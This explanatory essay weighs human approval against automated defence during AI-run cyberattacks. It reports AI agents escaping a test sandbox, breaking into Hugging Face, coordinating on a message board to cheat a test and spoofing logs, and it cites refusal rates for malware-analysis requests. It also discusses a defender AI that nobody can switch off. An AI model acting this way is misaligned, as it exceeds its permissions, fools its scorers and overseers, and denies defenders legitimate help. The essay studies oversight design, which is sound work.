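If a reviewer needs ten minutes and the damage happens in two, approval would come too late, so the organization must either let the machine act alone or do without the action. Ghanem would let the machine isolate a working server without human approval only if the server's owners have tested automatic restoration. Blocking a suspicious address is easier to allow because the block can expire by itself.

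Ghanem's rule prevents the machine from taking an action that is both urgent and irreversible, even when doing nothing would be worse. Reversibility is also hard to define outside a computer. A utility can reconnect a neighborhood in minutes, but it can't undo deaths from cold during the outage. Ghanem accepts that physical systems need separate treatment. The paper reports no new experiment, so its claim that sampling works better than approving every action when there are very many actions is still a hypothesis.

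### The morning Colonial Pipeline stopped

People can also act within limits authorized in advance. Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer and told a supervisor in the control center, who ordered a halt. Staff began to shut down the pipeline at about 5:55, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles had stopped. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, described this sequence to the Senate the following month. Employees didn't need his approval because Colonial had given them the authority to stop work they thought unsafe.

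The order took less than an hour, even though Colonial had never shut down its whole pipeline system this way before. The employees didn't know who the attackers were or how far they had got. The attackers had entered the office network through an old remote-access account, and investigators later found no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls. The shutdown guarded against a danger that apparently didn't exist, but nobody could have known that at six in the morning.

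Colonial had settled in advance who could stop the pipeline, but it hadn't prepared well enough to restart it. The shutdown took 15 minutes. The restart began on the evening of May 12, and deliveries needed several more days to return to normal. Thousands of gas stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers bought more than they needed. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, alleging that Colonial had failed to plan properly for a manual restart and that this had made the shortages worse.

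The case also shows that an outsider can easily trigger a broad stop-work rule. The attackers wanted money, but a ransom note in the office network was enough to stop the flow of fuel. If Colonial had been able to separate its office network from its control systems and run the pipeline by hand, staff could have taken a smaller step before shutting the pipeline down.

### Setting and overriding the limits

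Colonial's employees had to protect the pipeline and the people near it. Drivers in Georgia and the Carolinas suffered much of the harm from the shutdown but had no part in setting the rule. An owner who sets the limits alone will tend to give too little weight to such harm, so regulators should have a say where a false activation would hurt the public. Ghanem's safeguard is a named owner independent of the team that builds or runs the AI models. Supervisors may adjust the envelope within that owner's policy, but any change needs a recorded human decision.

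Companies that develop advanced AI set similar limits for themselves. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes policies in which a developer commits in advance to safety measures that apply once a model shows a dangerous ability. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has a yellow line, which calls for more oversight, and a red line, which can lead to restrictions on development or release. These policies are weakened because the developer usually runs the test and loses money if the model crosses the line. Developers can also rewrite a voluntary policy. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

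Somebody must be able to override a trigger or an envelope when it is clearly doing harm. But if a supervisor can switch off a defense with a password, so can an intruder who has stolen it. Ghanem wants the power to halt a system to come from outside the machinery that an attacker may have compromised, and wants organizations to rehearse and time its use. It would be sensible to let one person switch on a defense that does little harm when it runs by mistake, but to require two people to switch it off.

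Some attacks won't fit any plan. The British vaccine contract, for instance, covers only influenza. Rules based on effects cover more cases than rules based on causes. "If we can't trust our instruments, we stop and run by hand" applies whether the cause is a ransom gang, a rogue AI or a flooded server room. Colonial had a rule like this, so its staff could act before they understood the attack. When even such a rule doesn't apply, the organization needs someone on duty with general authority to act and enough practice to use it.

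### Whether this only moves the decision

These measures still depend on human judgment, but people exercise it in advance. People chose the six index points in Chicago and the 12 weeks in the bonds, and people will choose what goes into an action envelope. The objection to passive defenses was about time, and a decision someone made last year doesn't delay the response today.

The more serious problem is that whoever decides in advance doesn't know what the attack will look like, just as a government that puts antibiotics in people's homes has to pick the drug before it knows the strain. Suppose a person who sees the actual evidence makes the right choice 95 percent of the time, a fixed rule is right 85 percent of the time, and a wrong choice gains nothing. The rule is then better if waiting for the person would lose more than about 10.5 percent of the benefit. If the attack is so unusual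 that the rule is right only half the time, the rule is better only if waiting would lose more than about 47 percent.

Supporters of deciding early reply that people judge better without a deadline. Chatham House, a British policy institute, makes this case for AI emergencies, recommending that governments draft emergency powers during calm periods, have them take effect when specified conditions are met, and keep them under judicial and public scrutiny. Its model is an amendment to the ozone layer treaty. The amendment's text was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. Deciding early also gives officials time to consult the people a rule would burden and to ask outsiders to look for ways around it.

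A rule can fail even when its designers had plenty of time. The designers of China's circuit breaker and of the pandemic bonds had months or years, and both rules failed in their first real test. China's regulator could have checked past prices and seen that the index had fallen by more than 5 percent on several days in the summer of 2015. But past prices couldn't show how investors would behave once they knew about the limit. Only a trial could have shown that, perhaps with a 15-minute halt and no closure for the day. A rule made early is better than a hurried decision mainly when its makers use the extra time to test it and can fix its faults before an attacker finds them.

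## Human approval against attacks run by AI

Even an organization that tests its rules well beforehand will reserve some actions for people to approve during an attack. Otto and SammyDMartin argue that this puts a defender AI at a disadvantage, because its owners answer to the courts for what it does. They don't think it could just break the law for a good cause. They expect a public backlash that grows with the AI's power, until the AI might have to take over the world itself to keep acting even slightly illegally. Governments could give defender AI more freedom, but looser rules might also threaten citizens.

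### What the law lets a defender do

The legal limits depend on who runs the defender AI. Otto and SammyDMartin compare five possibilities:

| Who runs it | What it may do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few legal options outside those systems |
| Police | Stop lawbreakers | It must wait for a crime, and its powers end at the border |
| Army | Act abroad | The law of war, and the danger of escalation |
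| Security service | Act in secret, at home or abroad | Escalation if another state finds out |
| A government whose functions the AI has taken over | Anything the constitution allows | It may need a democratic mandate |

Much also depends on the owner of the attacking AI. A company that has lost control of its own AI can shut it down without asking a court. But if the owner does not believe that its AI is dangerous, or wants it to take power, perhaps only the police could intervene, and only after the AI had broken a law. If the AI gained power entirely through lawful persuasion, the police would never have grounds to act.

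The same difference already exists for ordinary malware. In 2021 the FBI needed a court's permission to delete attackers' programs from other people's email servers, while the owners could delete them whenever they liked.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust a powerful AI enough to let it use its abilities, even if it really is on their side, and that responsible owners will hesitate to use it aggressively. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would make up for this. The remaining options he considers are extreme, such as forcibly preventing everyone from building such AI, or relying on a friendly AI that doesn't let people correct it or switch it off, and he thinks they are unlikely to happen.

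A defender AI that nobody can switch off would never have to wait for human approval, but nobody could stop it if its makers had misjudged its aims. Avoiding slow oversight this way could create the danger that the AI was supposed to prevent.

Both arguments are thought experiments about AI powerful enough to take over. They are fairly convincing about the direction of the effect but don't establish its size. The defender also has lawful money, staff and communication channels, which can save time. For example, it can phone the company that hosts an attacker's server and ask it to shut the server down. A rogue AI that pays for servers with stolen money may lose them when the bank notices the theft, and it has to put some effort into hiding.

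### From the first machine to the second

The most widely quoted measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes. The company says intruders were 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

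These figures come from a vendor and cover criminal intrusions in general, not just those that AI carried out. Reaching a second machine also isn't usually the harm itself. Intruders spent months inside the Ukrainian power companies before they cut anyone's electricity.

Still, it is useful to compare the average intruder's 29 minutes with the time staff take to decide on an alarm. If each review takes six minutes, the decision comes after about 12 minutes when the staff are busy half the time, and after an hour when they are busy 90 percent of the time. Only the first desk would decide in time to stop the average intruder. Neither could stop one who needs 27 seconds, even if the alarm sounded at the moment of entry. An automatic rule might isolate the machine in time if it could recognize the intrusion that quickly.

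### Attackers who asked for approval

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its model Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that this estimate met with scepticism. The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic corrected it to say that the AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second, rather than thousands per second.

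The attackers kept human approval even though no law required it. They made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to go from studying a target to attacking it and which data to take. Anthropic gives two examples of how long this took:

| Stage | AI's work | Human review and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

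In both examples, approval took at most about 14 percent of the total time, so removing it would have made the attack at most 1.17 times as fast. These figures seem to cover only the time operators spent working. If an operator was asleep when the AI finished, the real delay could have been much longer.

The operators also had a practical reason to keep checking Claude's work, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work. A rogue AI would not have to wait for human approval, but it would still have to check which of its results were true. More reliable models will need less of this checking, so attackers' delays will probably shrink over time.

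Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended, and banned accounts as it found them during that time. It could do this on its own authority because the attackers were using its service. That authority was one advantage of being the lawful party, but it would not have helped if the attackers had run a model on their own computers.

### The Hugging Face breach from the defenders' side

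In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were copies of OpenAI models, mainly an unreleased research model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks OpenAI was testing. They left the isolated test environment and went looking for material that would help them solve the test. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) make it possible to follow what the defenders knew and did:

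| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run isn't required |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
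| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI begins containment and realizes that its own agents were probably responsible |
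| July 23 | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work using the research model's family |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked because the attacker had used them.

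The two companies' response times look quite different once they are split into stages:

| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | About two days or more after the break-in | Eight days after the break-in |
| Understand | Hours for a first reconstruction | About a day |
| Attribute | A week after the intrusion ended | About a day after the alert |
| Contain | Within days | First steps within about a day, the last known version after ten days |

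OpenAI took much longer to notice the attack than to approve a response. The July 19 alert came nearly six days after the last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered, at 14:14 UTC on July 13. Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion even if OpenAI had stopped every agent as soon as the alert came. Faster approval might have helped OpenAI itself, since agents were still attacking its own systems on July 19.

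The June 27 decision is more troubling. People reviewed the alert and correctly identified the source of the activity, but they let the run continue, even though activity from a known source can still be dangerous. The threshold formula suggests that they should have paused the run even on weak evidence, because pausing a test loses little. If the loss from a pause is a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, the pause is justified once the probability of serious trouble exceeds about 0.1 percent.

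Some relevant information also never reached the people who needed it. In late May an internal team had seen an agent get onto the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. In early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the agents were communicating or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings.

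A rule could have spared the on-call staff the June decision. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of research and incident reports, recommends that whoever runs such a test have a stop rule readily available, and that the organization decide beforehand who pauses the test and who notifies others. Siddik doesn't claim that this would have prevented the breach. But tests could stop automatically and restart only after a careful human review. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after taking the compromised service offline, and another week of review at that point would only have delayed a test.

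This account of who decided what comes mostly from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That period excludes both the June decision and the containment after July 19, so the investigation would not have covered any hours-long delay by managers in approving a shutdown.

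### Other attacks that nobody noticed

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. It therefore took OpenAI between one and three months to notice the access, and waiting for approval can't explain that delay, because nobody there knew there was anything to stop. The time from August to September is harder to interpret, because OpenAI could have been investigating the incident and deciding what to disclose at the same time.

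Anthropic's own test incidents followed a similar pattern. The company found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have had internet access. Siddik reports that in six of those runs, models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations after Anthropic had told the models they were in an offline simulation. A faster approval procedure would not have helped here either, but someone checking the network connection before the tests might have prevented all three incidents.

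These cases don't prove that detection always takes longer than approval, because they all involve AI companies that could stop their own tests without asking anyone. A hospital deciding whether to cut itself off from its suppliers would have to consult more people and would have more to lose if it was wrong.

### Deciding before anyone knows the culprit

Approval may take longest when officials think they must know who is attacking. RAND, an American research institute, has run crisis exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers. In one scenario, cyberattacks hit the United States, and it is unclear whether a foreign government or an AI outside human control is behind them. Participants found it hard to choose a response without knowing who was responsible, since threatening a foreign government would not stop a rogue AI and could start a war with a country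 that had no part in the attack.

Exercises like this are more useful for learning which questions people will argue about than for measuring how long a real government would take to decide. Players know that nobody will die if they choose badly, and they usually have a fixed number of hours.

Many protective measures don't depend on knowing who is behind an attack. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials and removed the intruding agents about a week before it learned whose they were. Officials could therefore approve defensive steps on their own systems immediately and leave retaliation for later. Attribution becomes urgent when only the owner of the attacking agents can shut the attack down. Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but it didn't control the computers they ran on, so they could still attack others until July 20.

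### Approval in name only

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from its intruder's logs. If a supervisor had to approve that many actions by a defender AI and spent ten seconds on each, the work would take about 49 hours without a break. Ten seconds is too short to judge a technical action properly, and nobody could keep up that pace for two days, so the approvals would be a formality and the AI would in effect make the decisions.

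However, a defender rarely needs to respond to each of the attacker's actions separately. Revoking one password can make thousands of the attacker's next steps impossible, and OpenAI blocked the whole test with a single measure. It makes more sense to ask people to approve a few broad steps they can understand than thousands of small ones.

Even a single approval can be a formality. The espionage operators spent at most ten minutes reviewing up to four hours of work, and they relied on a report the AI had written about itself. An approver at a hospital or power company could easily be in the same position, with a confidently worded summary and no way to check it. Such a procedure is still legally attractive because the organization can point to the person who signed.

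Organizations can test whether approvers catch mistakes by adding deliberate ones to the queue during drills. If an approver catches 18 out of 20, the delay for approval has some benefit. If the approver misses all 20, they would probably catch less than 14 percent of such mistakes in the long run, and the organization should either give them better information or let the machine act within an action envelope. Drills should also include correct requests, since an approver who refuses everything would catch every mistake.

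### Misleading or overloading the people who decide

An approver with plenty of time can still make the wrong decision if an attacker controls what they see. During the week of the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, according to Greenblatt (2026), and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to fool the scoring program. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined had been spoofed.

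The agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, not necessarily human supervisors, but a supervisor who relied on the same records could be fooled in the same way. Defenders should therefore keep a copy of the evidence somewhere the AI can't write to, and let approvers look at it directly.

Attackers can also split a harmful plan into harmless-looking requests. The people behind the 2025 espionage campaign tricked Claude this way, presenting the attack as routine technical tasks in a security test. Human approvers who see one request at a time can be tricked in the same way. The pattern would be easier to see if they periodically reviewed a whole day's activity, though each review would take longer.

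Impersonation is another danger. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. A video call with AI-generated fakes of his colleagues reassured him, and he transferred about $25 million to criminals. Attackers could use the same method to persuade control room operators to disconnect a region, or to ignore a real alarm by claiming that headquarters had already looked into it. Calling back on a known number is worth the few minutes it takes because it defeats most such attempts.

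An attacker who can't deceive the approver may still be able to delay approval by overloading them with requests. Suppose an AI attacks 30 organizations at once and each needs permission from the same official, who takes ten minutes per request. The last organization waits four hours and 50 minutes before the official looks at its case. If each organization had someone with authority to act, all 30 could get an answer in ten minutes. Human approval would be just as strict, but the attacker couldn't create a queue by attacking more targets.

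For steps that are easy to reverse, organizations can replace approval with a veto. The defender AI might announce that it will isolate a server in five minutes unless a manager objects. An attacker then can't prevent the isolation by flooding the manager with messages or cutting the phone lines. The attacker could still cause needless isolations by faking alarms, so a veto would be a poor choice for a step as disruptive as switching off a city's electricity.

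### How much of the attack really runs at machine speed

Siddik finds no measured speed advantage for attackers or defenders. Hugging Face says AI helped it reconstruct part of the attack in hours instead of days, but nobody ran the same investigation without AI for comparison. Researchers also lack a common measure of how quickly the two sides work. A proper experiment would run the same attack against teams with and without approval requirements, and count the damage from both the attack and the teams' mistakes.

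Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *BlueSTAR*, partly carried out such an experiment. They built a two-layer defender AI and tested it on two live practice networks against seven kinds of attack. The first layer follows fixed rules and reacts immediately to familiar threats. The second is a language model that compares evidence over time. In one attack, the signs of intrusion were too noisy for the rules. The rules alone lost all five protected assets, while the combined system saved them all. In another, an intruder kept returning with a stolen password. The rules kept ending the intruder's sessions, and the language model eventually blocked the password.

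These results support letting machines make more of the decisions, but the study compared two automated defenders, so it doesn't show how much requiring human approval would have weakened the defense. The researchers also excluded attackers who adapt to the defense or target the defense system itself, and a capable rogue AI would probably do both.

Even this system needs people to handle an organization's main administrator password. The password is often stored in dozens of services and scheduled tasks, with no reliable way to list them all, so resetting it during an attack could break the network. A reset could also take away the password that staff need for recovery. Boboila and colleagues conclude that no automated system can safely reset it. The system should instead block the intruder's access and hand the problem to a person.

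They also write that the Hugging Face attack moved faster than analysts can realistically respond. Its individual steps did, but the whole attack took days. According to Willison, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from their first foothold to full control of several clusters of machines. A ten-minute approval would have used about 1 percent of that time. The attack happened largely over a weekend, so having someone on duty to check the alerts would probably have helped more than removing approvals.

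Safety filters in commercial AI models also slowed defenders, separately from any need for human approval. The models refused to analyze the attack for Hugging Face because their filters couldn't distinguish a victim studying malicious code from a criminal writing it. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers. Siddik cites an unreviewed study in which models refused 34 percent of requests to analyze malware and 44 percent of requests to make systems more secure. OpenAI's agents, meanwhile, were running with many of their safeguards off. This difference puts lawful defenders at a real disadvantage, but a company can largely remove it by arranging access to a suitable model before it needs one.

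AI can also speed up much of a defender's work without gaining new authority. Reading logs, comparing alerts and drafting a shutdown order don't change anything outside the defender's own records, so they seldom need approval. In the cases from 2026, noticing and understanding the attacks took most of the time. A defender AI that did only this work and left every decision to people could remove much of the delay.

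Attacks in the physical world are slower still. An AI could choose a target for an anthrax attack in seconds, but the spores would take about four days to make the first people ill, and a new influenza virus would need weeks to spread. An intruder trying to damage a factory's machines through its computers usually has to get through the office network first, which gives defenders several chances to notice. In Otto and SammyDMartin's slower scenario, an AI gathers money, influence and factories for a long time before it strikes, and ten minutes of deliberation hardly matters during that period. In their faster scenario, an AI that expects its developers to replace it gambles on an immediate attack, perhaps hitting power, finance and communications together, and minutes could matter a great deal.

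On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to respond and no way to confirm the warning. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. His superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, but a system that launched weapons automatically on the warning would have started a nuclear war because of a sensor error.
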